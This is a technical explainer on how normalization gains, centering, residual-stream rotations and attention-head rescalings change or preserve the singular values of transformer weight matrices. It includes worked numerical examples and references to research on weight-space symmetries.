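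A folded matrix with the single row (1, 0, −1) maps (1, 1, −2), a rescaled normalized input whose entries sum to zero, to 1 + 2 = 3. Adding 100 to each entry of the row gives (101, 100, 99), and the output is still 101 + 100 − 198 = 3. The output doesn't change because the added part is 100 · (1, 1, 1), and no normalized input has a component along (1, 1, 1). But the singular value of a one-row matrix is the length of its row, so it rises from √2 ≈ 1.41 to √30,002 ≈ 173, and the top input direction becomes almost exactly (1, 1, 1).

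In a larger matrix, each row can have its own constant. These constants add a rank-one matrix to W · diag(γ), and when they are large, that matrix dominates the spectrum. Adding constants to rows can raise or lower the rank by one, whereas the other changes so far preserve it because they multiply rows or columns by positive numbers.

Centering removes the useless part by subtracting each row's mean from its entries, which turns (101, 100, 99) into (1, 0, −1). This multiplies the folded matrix on the right by P = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the vector of d ones. P is an orthogonal projection, so it never lengthens a vector, and centering therefore cannot raise any singular value. All versions of the matrix that differ only by a constant added to each row have the same centered form, which has the smallest singular values among them.

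The direction (1, 1, …, 1) is free only after folding. In the stored weights, the free direction has entries 1/γⱼ, because the products of 1/γⱼ and γⱼzⱼ add up to the sum of the zⱼ, which is zero. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) prove in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* that the output of a LayerNorm never varies along this direction. They also tested 14 transformer architectures with random initial weights, and the direction of least variation after the final norm matched the prediction to four decimal places in all nine LayerNorm models and in none of the five RMSNorm models. Gains normally start at one, so that test probably checked little more than the all-ones direction, but the proof holds for any nonzero gains.

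RMSNorm's output has no direction in which its component is always zero. If the entries of the input are independent standard normal variables, the normalized vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The rows (1, 0, −1) and (101, 100, 99) therefore compute different outputs in an RMSNorm model. For example, RMSNorm with gains of one leaves the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, and the rows map it to 0 and 300.

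### The TransformerLens procedure

TransformerLens is a Python library for studying the internals of language models. The documentation for its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes a function that folds and centers by default. The table lists the steps in the notation used here, where a matrix multiplies a column vector. TransformerLens stores its matrices transposed, so its rows are columns here.

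| Step | Change | Effect on singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the shift | b becomes b + Wβ | None |
| Fold the gain | W becomes W · diag(γ) | Changes those of reading matrices and the unembedding |
| Center the reading weights | Subtract its mean from each row of the folded matrix | Can only lower them |
| Center the writing weights | Subtract its mean from each column | Can only lower those of writing matrices and embeddings |
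| Center the unembedding | Subtract from each column its mean over the vocabulary | Can only lower those of the unembedding |
| Fold the value biases | Move them into the attention layer's output bias | None |

The new bias must be computed from the original W, before the gain is folded in. For example, if W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and β = (1, 0), then Wβ = (2, 1), but the folded matrix would wrongly give (1, 0.5).

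Centering must come after folding, because the entries of z sum to zero but those of γ ⊙ z usually do not. In a LayerNorm with only two channels, z is always (1, −1) or (−1, 1). For z = (1, −1), the layer with W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and γ = (0.5, 2) outputs (−1, −3.5). Folding and then centering gives [[−0.5, 0.5], [−1.75, 1.75]], which produces the same output. Centering first gives [[0.25, −1], [−0.25, 1]], which changes the output to (1.25, −1.25). The correct centered matrix has singular values of about 2.57 and 0. The zero is correct because the inputs to this layer lie along a single line.

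Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, one can also center the weights that write to the residual stream. If every component that reads the stream subtracts the mean first, nothing a layer writes along the all-ones direction can affect the output, so one can delete that part from the writing matrices, their biases and the embeddings. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm do the same thing to it.

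In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing a network's predictions, which made inference 2 to 12 percent faster. They show that for the replacement to be exact, everything that reaches the norm must come from linear layers, or from layers whose output already has a mean of zero, with only additions and multiplications by constants in between. A ReLU or a concatenation of vectors just before the norm generally rules out an exact replacement.

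The last centering step subtracts the vocabulary mean from the unembedding. This shifts all the logits for a given input by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change, but anyone who studies the logits themselves will notice the difference.

Folding the gains twice is one of several mistakes that produce a plausible spectrum belonging to no equivalent network. Someone might take weights that TransformerLens has already folded and multiply them by the gains from the original file. The result is W · diag(γ²), which in the example has singular values of 8.96 and 0.33 instead of 4.56 and 0.66.

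A transformer normalizes the residual stream once more after its last layer, and the gain of this final norm folds into the unembedding matrix. A program that only loops over the layers will miss it. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, but the final gain applies only to unembedding, so folding requires a separate copy of the matrix.

Some models store the gain minus one, and the norm adds 1 back before multiplying. The documentation for Modular's *RMSNorm* gives the offset for "Gemma-style" normalization as 1.0. With this offset, gains of (0.5, 2) are stored as (−0.5, 1), and folding the stored numbers without adding 1 gives singular values of about 2.42 and 0.62. After a correct fold, the stored numbers should be 0 rather than 1, so that the gains are 1.

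A model's family does not reliably indicate whether its normalization layers add 1 to the stored weights. In *gemma 4 E2B FlashNorm*, a folded copy of one of Google's Gemma 4 models, open-machine set the folded norm weights to one. The copy still computes the same function as the original, so Gemma 4 evidently does not add the 1.

Centering an RMSNorm model does more damage because it deletes a direction that the model uses. The TransformerLens documentation tells users to turn off bias folding and the centering of reading weights when they fold an RMSNorm. Centering the writing weights of an RMSNorm model is wrong for the same reason, but centering the unembedding remains valid.

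It is also easy to multiply the wrong side of the matrix. The common implementation of GPT-2 stores weights with inputs as rows, and most other models store them with inputs as columns. When a matrix is square, multiplying the wrong side raises no error.

Comparing the network's outputs before and after processing catches all of these mistakes except the harmless shift of the logits. The outputs should agree about as closely as in the open-machine fold, where the identity held to about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. For this kind of model in single precision, the developers cite a largest logit difference of 0.00056. Compression tools perform the same steps. For example, the LLM Compressor code that vLLM documents has one function that fuses norm gains into the linear layers behind them and another that centers the embeddings. A downloaded model may therefore already be folded.

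### Gains in trained models

The practical effect of folding depends on how uneven the gains are. Transposing a matrix does not change its singular values, so the bound for rescaled rows also holds when folding multiplies the columns by the gains. If all the gains in a layer lie within 10 percent of each other, folding changes the ratio of two singular values by at most about 10 percent.

In many models the gains vary far more between layers than within one. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 pretrained language models from nine families and found that the gains before the MLP grow with depth in most of them. Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B did not clearly follow this pattern, and the gains before the attention layers showed no clear trend in any of the models that normalize only the input of each layer. Where the pattern holds, the stored singular values of the MLP reading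 matrices understate the strength of later layers relative to early ones.

Srivastava and Kanan also tracked the gains of individual channels across the layers of LLaMA-2 7B. About 99 percent of the channels stayed close to one shared curve. The rest deviated strongly. Some had gains near zero throughout, and others had a high gain before one kind of layer and a low gain before the other.

Those near-zero gains make the bound useless for LLaMA-2 7B, since it then allows almost any decrease. A tighter limit comes from supposing the gain equals c on all but k channels. Then W · diag(γ) differs from cW in only k columns, so the difference has rank at most k. By Weyl's inequality, a standard result on sums of matrices, the i-th singular value after folding is at least c · σᵢ₊ₖ(W) and, for i greater than k, at most c · σᵢ₋ₖ(W). If 1% of the 4,096 channels in LLaMA-2 7B are outliers, k is about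 41. These outliers could create or remove a few dozen large singular values, but they would shift the rest of the spectrum, which has thousands of values, by at most 41 places. The remaining gains are only roughly equal, which adds some error. On this estimate, folding could strongly affect measures that depend on the largest singular value, such as stable rank, while leaving the overall shape of the spectrum about the same.

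The size of the gains varies a good deal between models:

- Liu, Costello and Costello (2025), in *Zero-centered Re-parameterization of LayerNorm*, a post on the blog of the company Ceramic AI, plotted the mean gain of every norm in several open models. The means lay between 0 and 1 in OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi-4 but reached about 300 in Gemma 3.
- *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports gains of about 2 in models with linear attention, a cheaper variant, and often about 100 in models with ordinary softmax attention.

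These findings need not conflict, since the mean gain can be below 1 even when a few gains are very large. Liu and colleagues also found negative means in Gemma 3 and took them as a sign that something had gone wrong in training. The negative values may instead come from how Gemma 3 stores each gain, which is as the gain minus one. If they plotted the stored numbers, a value of −0.5 represents an ordinary gain of 0.5.

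The evidence is mixed on whether the channels with the largest activations also have the largest gains. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes small transformers trained from scratch, in which a few channels develop very large values. The eight largest channels had gains of about 0.65 to 0.84, while the median for the bulk of the channels was about 1.25, so folding shrinks the columns for those eight by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 relative to a typical column. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite effect. The number of channels with unusually large values rose sharply after normalization and fell again when the researchers altered those channels' gains. The effect of folding on a particular spectrum is therefore hard to predict without doing the multiplication.

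Gains also show finer differences between channels. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that 345 of the 2,048 channels in one Llama-3.2-1B norm have exactly the same stored gain, but no two channels have the same gains in all 33 of the model's norms.

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports one channel in BERT whose gain is among the six largest of 768 in the first LayerNorm of each of the first ten layers. *BERT Busters* (2021) lists two others whose LayerNorm weights are consistently among the largest or smallest. Folding is more complicated in BERT than in GPT-2 or Llama because BERT normalizes after adding a layer's output to the residual stream, so the gain affects both the next layer's input and the stream itself. Moving the gain into the next layer's matrices would require a matching change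 to the stream.

### Why models have gains at all

Wang and colleagues, at ByteDance and Peking University, studied why designers keep the gains in RMSNorm if a network can do without them. The largest standard Llama model they trained had just over a billion parameters, of which 80,640, or about 0.008 percent, were gains. Gains in front of a matrix can be folded into it, so they do not enlarge the set of functions the model can compute.

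Normalization gains nevertheless help training. Wang and colleagues trained Llama models with 120 million parameters, with and without gains. At the same peak learning rate, the model without gains ended with a loss about 0.028 higher and needed about 1.4 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. With its learning rate tuned separately, its loss was still about 0.015 higher.

An earlier experiment gave a different result. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) reports that removing the gain and shift from LayerNorm did not hurt performance on six of eight datasets, which covered tasks such as translation and text classification. Those tests used different models and metrics, and they could easily have missed a difference of 0.015 in loss.

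To explain the benefit, Wang and colleagues analysed a single linear layer after a normalization layer, trained in infinitely small steps on random inputs. If the gains start at one and the stored matrix starts at zero, training keeps γⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² equal to 1, where wⱼ is column j of the stored matrix and γⱼ is its gain. As a column grows, its gain grows too, which speeds up further learning in that column.

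Folding would change the spectrum in such a layer. By the same equation, two stored columns of lengths 1 and 3 have gains of √2 and √10, or about 1.41 and 3.16. After folding, their lengths are 1.41 and 9.49. The ratio between them rises from 3 to 6.7, so the layer scales its inputs more unevenly than the stored matrix alone would.

The equation for this simple case implies that no gain can fall below 1 in size, but Liu and colleagues found mean gains between 0 and 1 in OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi-4. Practical training uses a different optimizer from the simple case and often applies weight decay, a steady pull toward zero, to the weights but not to the gains.

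Wang and colleagues also gave the query, key and value matrices separate gains, and did the same for W_gate and W_up. This lowered the loss of the 0.12-billion-parameter model without changing the set of functions it could represent. Equivalent ways of writing a function can therefore train differently, as they did in the rescaled networks of Neyshabur and colleagues. With separate gains, each of these matrices in the finished model has its own s.

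### When the norm comes after the matrix

A norm can also sit behind a matrix, where it makes some of the matrix's own scale irrelevant. Batch normalization, common in image networks, standardizes each hidden unit separately. For every unit, it subtracts the mean of that unit's values over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain and shift. Multiplying a row of the weight matrix by a positive number multiplies the unit's mean and standard deviation by the same number, and the division cancels it. (Here and below, this ignores the tiny constant ε.)

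Suppose that W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] comes before a batch norm and that its two inputs vary independently with variance 1. The first unit's values have a standard deviation of √5. Multiplying the first row by 10 raises this to 10√5, but batch norm divides by the standard deviation, so its output doesn't change. The singular values go from 3 and 1 to 22.4 and 1.34, as they did when the same rescaling was applied to a hidden ReLU layer. The ReLU case required a matching change to the next layer's weights, but with batch norm no other weights need to change.

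After training, batch norm uses fixed averages of the mean and variance in place of those from the current batch. This makes it a fixed linear operation, which engineers routinely fold into the matrix before it, as Guo and colleagues note. Folding multiplies row i by γᵢ and divides it by the unit's standard deviation. The folded matrix does not depend on the scale of the stored rows. If a ReLU follows, the hidden-unit rescaling still applies to the folded rows, so their scale remains arbitrary.

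Some recent language models apply an RMSNorm to the output of each attention or MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. This norm divides the whole output vector by one number, so it cancels a rescaling of the layer's last matrix only when every row is scaled by the same factor. If the matrix produces (3, 4), RMSNorm with gains of one turns it into about (0.85, 1.13), and it does the same to (30, 40). Multiplying only the first row by 10 gives (30, 4), which becomes about (1.40, 0.19). The ratios between the matrix's singular values are therefore still meaningful, but their absolute size is not. The same holds for W_up in a gated MLP, because scaling W_up scales the layer's output by the same factor.

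| Position of the norm | What is arbitrary in the stored matrix | What to decompose |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before W | The scale of each column | W · diag(γ) |
| LayerNorm before W | The scale of each column, and a constant along each row after folding | W · diag(γ) with centered rows |
| Batch norm after W | The scale of each row | W with the batch norm folded in |
| RMSNorm after W | One factor for the whole matrix | W, using only ratios of singular values |

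Srivastava and Kanan list OLMo 2 among the models that normalize only the output of each layer. Its attention and MLP layers read the residual stream directly, so their reading matrices have no preceding gain to fold in. Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output. Several models also normalize queries and keys inside the attention layer, and Gemma 4 does this to the values as well, separately for each head. When a head's queries, keys or values are normalized this way, the overall scale of that head's part of the corresponding weight matrix has no effect.

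The gain of an output norm is harder to fold into the weights than that of an input norm. Wang and colleagues point out that no linear layer immediately follows it, so it affects which functions the layer can compute. Folding it backwards into W is also inexact, because the norm divides by the length of Wh, where h is the input to W, before the gain acts. The layer therefore writes diag(γ)Wh divided by a number that varies from token to token. Decomposing diag(γ)W gives the right directions in the residual stream, but the singular values do not determine how much the layer writes.

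In the Gemma-2-2B writing matrices that Manvi and Tajreen decomposed, a mode with a singular value of 10 in one layer is not necessarily stronger than a mode with a singular value of 5 in another, because the output norm would cancel a doubling of either matrix. Srivastava and Kanan found that the gains of the MLP output norms in Gemma 2 and GLM-4 grow almost steadily with depth. Much of the difference in how strongly layers write to the residual stream therefore comes from these gains, which an SVD of the writing matrix leaves out.

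## Rescaling the residual stream and attention heads

In GPT-2 and the Llama models, the gains come before the reading matrices, so folding them into those matrices does not change the singular values of the writing matrices. The overall scale of those singular values is still arbitrary, because every layer normalizes the residual stream before reading it (pre-norm).

To rescale the whole stream by a positive number c, we multiply everything that enters it by c: the token and position embeddings, the attention and MLP output matrices, and the biases of those matrices. The stream then starts at c times its old value. The first norm divides by the stream's length, so the first layer receives the same input as before and writes c times its old output. The same happens at every later layer, and the final norm removes the factor before the unembedding. Zhao, Walters and Yu's survey *Symmetry in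 Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) includes this insensitivity to scale among the common symmetries of normalization layers.

For example, suppose the stream starts as (3, 4) and a layer adds (1, 0). The result, (4, 4), becomes (1, 1) after an RMSNorm with gains of one. With c = 10, the stream starts as (30, 40), the layer adds (10, 0), and the result, (40, 40), also becomes (1, 1). Rescaling the writing matrix but not the embeddings would give (3, 4) + (10, 0) = (13, 4), which becomes about (1.35, 0.42).

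The rescaling multiplies every singular value of the writing matrices by c and leaves those of the reading matrices unchanged. If the top singular value is 20 for an MLP's first matrix and 5 for its last, then c = 10 raises the 5 to 50, making the last matrix's the larger of the two. Comparing the size of a reading matrix with that of a writing matrix is therefore meaningless. The ratio between two writing matrices stays the same because c multiplies both, although rescaling the hidden units of a gated MLP can still change it.

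Exact equality requires multiplying ε, the small constant inside the norm, by c². If m is the mean square of the entries of x, RMSNorm divides x by √(m + ε) and cx by √(c²m + ε), so c cancels completely only with this change to ε. Without it, enlarging the stream is harmless in practice, but shrinking the stream may noticeably change the norm's output. With m = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and c = 0.01, the mean square falls to 10⁻⁴, only ten times ε, and the output shrinks by about 5 percent.

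GPT-2 needs another correction because it uses one matrix both to embed and to unembed tokens. Multiplying that matrix by c also multiplies the logits by c. Dividing the final norm's gain and shift by c cancels this. Without that step, c = 2 would change a 73-to-27 probability split between two tokens to 88-to-12.

The placement of the norms determines which matrices change. In Gemma 2, a norm follows each writing matrix and would cancel a factor of c applied to that matrix, so one multiplies the norm's gain by c instead. OLMo 2 also has norms on the layer outputs, but its layers read the stream without normalizing it first, so one must also divide the reading matrices by c. Rescaling the stream in OLMo 2 therefore changes the singular values of the reading matrices but not those of the writing matrices.

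### Single channels and rotations

Multiplying each channel of the residual stream by its own positive factor changes the function unless all the factors are equal. For example, RMSNorm with gains of one turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the first channel gives (6, 4), which RMSNorm turns into (1.18, 0.78). Halving the first column of the reading matrices to compensate has the same effect as giving the original layer (0.59, 0.78), which is 0.69 times the original normalized vector. For a token whose stream is (4, 3), the same changes multiply the normalized vector by 0.59. Because this factor varies from token to token, no fixed change to the weights can undo it.

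In a wide model, rescaling one ordinary channel would do very little damage. If 4,096 channels have equal size, doubling one of them increases the length of the residual stream vector by about 0.04 percent. Rescaling one of the few channels that hold very large values would matter much more.

Rotations of the stream do preserve the function, as Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved for transformers with RMSNorm. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. The rotated network uses

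writing matrices and embeddings: W → QW,
writing biases: b → Qb,
reading matrices and unembedding: W → WQᵀ.

Rotating the residual stream from x to Qx preserves its length, so the norm divides by the same number as before and, as the derivation in *GLF-Q* (2026) shows, ε needs no correction. Qᵀ undoes the rotation when a layer reads the stream.

The gains must be absorbed into the reading matrices before Q is applied, because a gain multiplies one channel and Q mixes the channels. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, does this. LayerNorm is another obstacle because subtracting the mean singles out the all-ones direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Ashkboos and colleagues first convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm by centering the writing weights. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024)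 keeps LayerNorm and allows only rotations that leave the all-ones vector unchanged.

All layers add to the same stream, so they must all use the same Q. *ARO* (2026) stresses that this Q must also apply to the embeddings and the unembedding. Using a different rotation in each layer would require an extra matrix on the skip connection, which van Nierop describes as an extension of the standard design.

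Rotations leave every singular value unchanged. If W = UΣVᵀ, then QW = (QU)ΣVᵀ, which is an SVD with the same Σ and rotated output directions. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the reading matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] into about [[2.12, −0.71], [2.12, 0.71]]. The new columns are perpendicular and have lengths 3 and 1, so the singular values are still 3 and 1. But the top mode read both channels equally before the rotation and now reads only the first, so any claim about which channels a mode uses depends on the rotation. If a rotated copy of a model has a different spectrum from the original, the difference comes from the folding or centering done before the rotation.

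SliceGPT uses this freedom to compress models. It rotates the residual stream so that the channels line up with the directions in which the activations vary most, then deletes the channels with the least variation. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25 percent of the parameters while keeping 99 percent of performance on zero-shot tasks for LLaMA-2 70B and OPT 66B, and 90 percent for the smaller Phi-2.

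### Models without normalization

In a transformer with no normalization, no layer divides by the length of the stream vector, so any invertible matrix A can replace Q. Matrices that write to the stream change from W to AW, matrices that read from it change from W to WA⁻¹, and the stream carries Ax instead of x. A diagonal A scales each channel by its own factor. These rescalings can greatly change the singular values of the weight matrices.

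The choice of A can even make a chosen matrix's spectrum flat. If a reading matrix W is square and invertible, setting A = W turns it into WW⁻¹ = I, whose singular values are all 1. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, use this to eliminate the query matrix of any one layer in such a transformer. The other matrices that touch the stream absorb the change. A model with tied embeddings then needs separate embedding and unembedding matrices, because the embedding is multiplied by A and the unembedding by A⁻¹.

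Karbevski and Mijoski also trained small GPT-style models from scratch with every query matrix fixed at the identity. With adjusted scaling of the attention scores, one such model with 117 million parameters matched a standard model with 124 million. Their proof does not cover these models, which kept their normalization layers. Still, the models did well with query matrices whose singular values are all equal.

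Language models without normalization exist. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm, which varies from token to token, with a constant equal to its average over a batch of text. Doing this to every norm at once broke the model irreparably, so they did it one norm at a time and fine-tuned in between. They started with the norms before the MLP layers, followed by those before the attention layers and then the final norm. An extra term in the training loss kept the standard deviation similar across token positions.

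The table gives the loss on text from the Pile, a large public collection, after Baroni and colleagues removed sequences containing tokens that never occur in their fine-tuning data.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original | Fine-tuned with norms | Norms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
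| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing the norms raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.10 over the original. Part of this came from the fine-tuning itself, and in GPT-2 Large nearly all of it did. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the models that kept their norms. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without norms had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the medians were 1.09 and 1.01. The difference in averages came from a tiny number of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident.

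In these models, what remains of each norm can be folded into the reading weights and biases, after which any invertible A preserves the function exactly. This is not true of the original GPT-2, because its norms still divide by a number that depends on the token. Freezing all of these norms at once failed, which shows that the model relies on them.

### Attention heads

Attention heads allow arbitrary invertible matrices even in models with normalization. A head computes a value vector W_V x for each position, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and multiplies the result by its output matrix W_O. The weights in the average are single numbers, so a matrix M applied to every value vector passes through the average unchanged, and M⁻¹ can remove it afterwards:

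W_V → MW_V, W_O → W_O M⁻¹.

The value bias, if there is one, becomes Mb_V. M can be any invertible matrix because there is no activation function between the value and output matrices. A ReLU there would limit M to positive scaling and permutation.

For instance, let W_V be the identity matrix and W_O = diag(3, 1), so that the value matrix has a flat spectrum and the output matrix has a dominant mode. Rescaling with M = diag(3, 1) changes W_V to diag(3, 1) and W_O to the identity. The dominant mode is now in the value matrix, but the product W_O W_V is still diag(3, 1).

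If the rows of W_V are linearly independent, M can be chosen to give W_V any list of positive singular values. Setting M = (W_V W_Vᵀ)^(−1/2) makes the rows perpendicular unit vectors, so every singular value becomes 1. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix then produces any other list. Rescaling hidden ReLU units leaves the angles between rows fixed, which limits the possible singular values, but M can change those angles. M leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged, and the top singular value of that product is at most the product of the top singular values of W_O and W_V, so M cannot make both small.

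Models usually store the value matrices of all the heads in a layer as one tall matrix. Multiplying one head's part of this matrix by 100 and dividing its part of the output matrix by 100 doesn't change what the head adds to the residual stream, but the stored matrix's top singular values and vectors then come from that head.

Queries and keys have a similar freedom. A head scores how much position i should attend to position j by the dot product of a query W_Q xᵢ and a key W_K xⱼ, divided by a constant. This equals xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K xⱼ up to that constant, so the change

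W_Q → M⁻ᵀW_Q, W_K → MW_K

leaves every score alone, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M⁻¹. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that the query and key biases must change in the same way as their matrices. Morrow also shows that the key bias has no effect in the first place, since it shifts all the scores of a query equally and softmax ignores such a shift.

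*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem from earlier work that these changes and renumbering the heads are the only ways to change the weights of a standard attention layer without changing its function. The theorem assumes that all the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product. Both assumptions hold for almost all weights.

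Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant directions in the smallest GPT-2, equal to only 1.3 percent of its parameters. About four fifths of these directions come from the attention heads, and they are enough to give each head's value matrix any spectrum. The rest are rotations of the residual stream, which don't affect singular values.

Kim tested how rescaling attention heads affects a method that deletes the heads with the smallest gradients. One test used a version of ELECTRA, an older language model, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Multiplying each head's query matrix by its own factor and dividing its key matrix by the same factor left the predictions unchanged, but it changed four of the 22 heads that the method chose to delete. Deleting one set left the model with 94.84 percent accuracy, and deleting the other left it with 50.92 percent, about as good as guessing.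 This was the largest difference in 14 such tests. The method uses gradients, but the rescaling also multiplies the singular values of each head's query matrix by the head's factor and divides those of its key matrix by the same factor.

Kim also measured how much the norms of paired matrices differ in eight public models. Balancing a pair multiplies one matrix by a factor and divides the other by it, and factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would make the norms equal. The ratio of the norms is the square of the factor, so the smaller norm was at least 70 percent of the larger, which is a mild difference in overall size. The norms don't measure how evenly the modes within a head are split between the two matrices, which a full matrix M can also change.

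### Restrictions in newer models

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which the Llama and Qwen models use, removes most of the freedom in queries and keys. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between two positions at distance Δ depends on W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K, where R(Δ) is the combined rotation. M therefore cancels with its inverse only if it commutes with R(Δ) for every Δ. Tran and colleagues find that this leaves one rotation and one positive factor for each pair, as does Bento (2026) in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*.

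A head with 128 entries per query has 64 pairs, each with a rotation angle and a scale factor, which gives 128 free numbers, compared with 16,384 for a general M. The rotations do not change singular values. Each scale factor multiplies two rows of W_Q and divides the matching two rows of W_K. This is like rescaling hidden units, except that two rows share each factor, and the same bound on the spectrum applies.

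RoPE adds no restriction on the value and output matrices, but accounting for it lowers some published counts of redundant directions. Van Nierop counts 201 million in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, treating its queries and keys as unrestricted. With RoPE, the count falls to about 118 million.

Many recent models save memory by letting several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix (grouped-query attention). *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that all the query heads in such a group must share the same change to their values. If W_V becomes MW_V, each head's output matrix W_O must become W_OM⁻¹. The output matrices keep their relative sizes if M is a scalar, but a more general M can change their sizes by different factors. Similarly, every query matrix in the group must compensate for a change to the shared key matrix, and RoPE limits which changes are allowed.

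Query-key normalization is even more restrictive. It divides each query and key by its own length, so M can only rotate the vectors and scale them all by the same factor, which the normalization cancels. Neither operation changes the ratios between the singular values of a head's query matrix or those of its key matrix.

| Type of attention | Allowed change to queries and keys | Allowed change to values and output |
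|---|---|---|
| Standard, as in GPT-2 | Any invertible M for each head | Any invertible M for each head |
| With RoPE | A rotation and a positive factor for each pair of entries | Any invertible M for each head |
| With RoPE and shared key-value heads | The same, but one choice per group | Any invertible M, one per group |
| With RoPE and query-key normalization | Rotations, and one overall factor for each matrix | Any invertible M for each head, or one per group if heads share values |

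### The value-output and query-key products

Multiplying a head's paired matrices together removes M:

(W_O M⁻¹)(MW_V) = W_O W_V,
(M⁻ᵀW_Q)ᵀ(MW_K) = W_QᵀW_K.

Head rescaling therefore does not change the singular values of these products, and Bento lists those of the value-output product as part of a head's "invariant signature". Millidge and Black decomposed the same product in their study of GPT-2, so the choice of M does not affect their results for attention heads, as it would have if they had decomposed W_V or W_O separately.

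The product also gives a natural way to choose M. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) describes a balanced factorization of the query-key product, in which each factor has the square roots of the product's singular values. The same factorization of the value-output product diag(3, 1) makes both W_V and W_O equal to diag(√3, 1), or about diag(1.73, 1).

Rescaling the stream by c multiplies the value-output product W_O W_V and all its singular values by c, because W_O is a writing matrix and W_V a reading matrix. The factor is the same for every head, so comparisons between heads remain valid. The query-key product does not change, because both its matrices are reading matrices. Comparing the size of a head's value-output product with that of its query-key product is therefore as meaningless as comparing a writing matrix with a reading matrix. Both products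 also depend on how the file divides scale between gains and weights, unless one folds the gains into the weights.

A large singular value in the query-key product does not necessarily affect attention. Part of the product may add the same amount to a query's scores at every position, for example by reading a component that all the keys share, and this shift does not change the softmax output. In a model with RoPE, W_QᵀW_K also describes only the score at distance zero, and the matrix for distance Δ is W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K.

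Bento uses this dependence on distance to define a measure of a head, ρ. It is the average squared size of the difference between W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K and W_QᵀW_K over a range of distances, divided by the squared size of W_QᵀW_K. The changes to M that RoPE allows do not affect ρ. Bento compared ρ with how strongly heads act as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads always had a ρ in the lowest 30 percent. So ρ, which head rescaling cannot change, can predict something about a head's behaviour from the weights alone, though many heads with low ρ are not strong induction heads.

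In a model without normalization, an invertible change of basis A in the residual stream can change even the singular values of the products. It turns the value-output product P into APA⁻¹. For P = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and A = diag(10, 1), the result is [[0, 10], [0.1, 0]]. The singular values change from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1, while the eigenvalues remain 1 and −1. The query-key product G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, which can have different eigenvalues as well. For example, the same A turns the identity matrix into diag(0.01, 1). The singular values of a head's products in the normalization-free versions of GPT-2 therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of A.

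## Does training already settle the scale?

One objection to these examples is that researchers analyse the weights that training produced, not randomly rescaled ones. Training ends at one of many sets of weights that compute the same function. If the same rule always determined which one, the raw singular values might still carry information about the computation.

The reply has support. Under ideal conditions, training keeps each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights in a fixed relation, and weight decay makes their norms equal. In practice, training departs from these conditions in ways that depend on the optimizer and its settings.

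### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. Take the unit y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) again. Changing w₁ to cw₁ and w₂ to w₂/c leaves the loss L the same for every c > 0, so the derivative of L with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, the chain rule turns this into

w₁ · ∂L/∂w₁ − w₂ · ∂L/∂w₂ = 0.

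Under gradient flow, it follows that

d/dt (w₁² − w₂²) = −2(w₁ · ∂L/∂w₁ − w₂ · ∂L/∂w₂) = 0.

The difference between the squared weights therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. For a unit with incoming weights w_in, outgoing weights w_out and bias b, the same argument shows that ‖w_in‖² + b² − ‖w_out‖² stays constant. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves this for fully connected networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU or linear units. The result holds for any training data and any differentiable loss. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) compares conservation laws like this one to Noether's theorem in physics, which links symmetries to conserved quantities such as energy.

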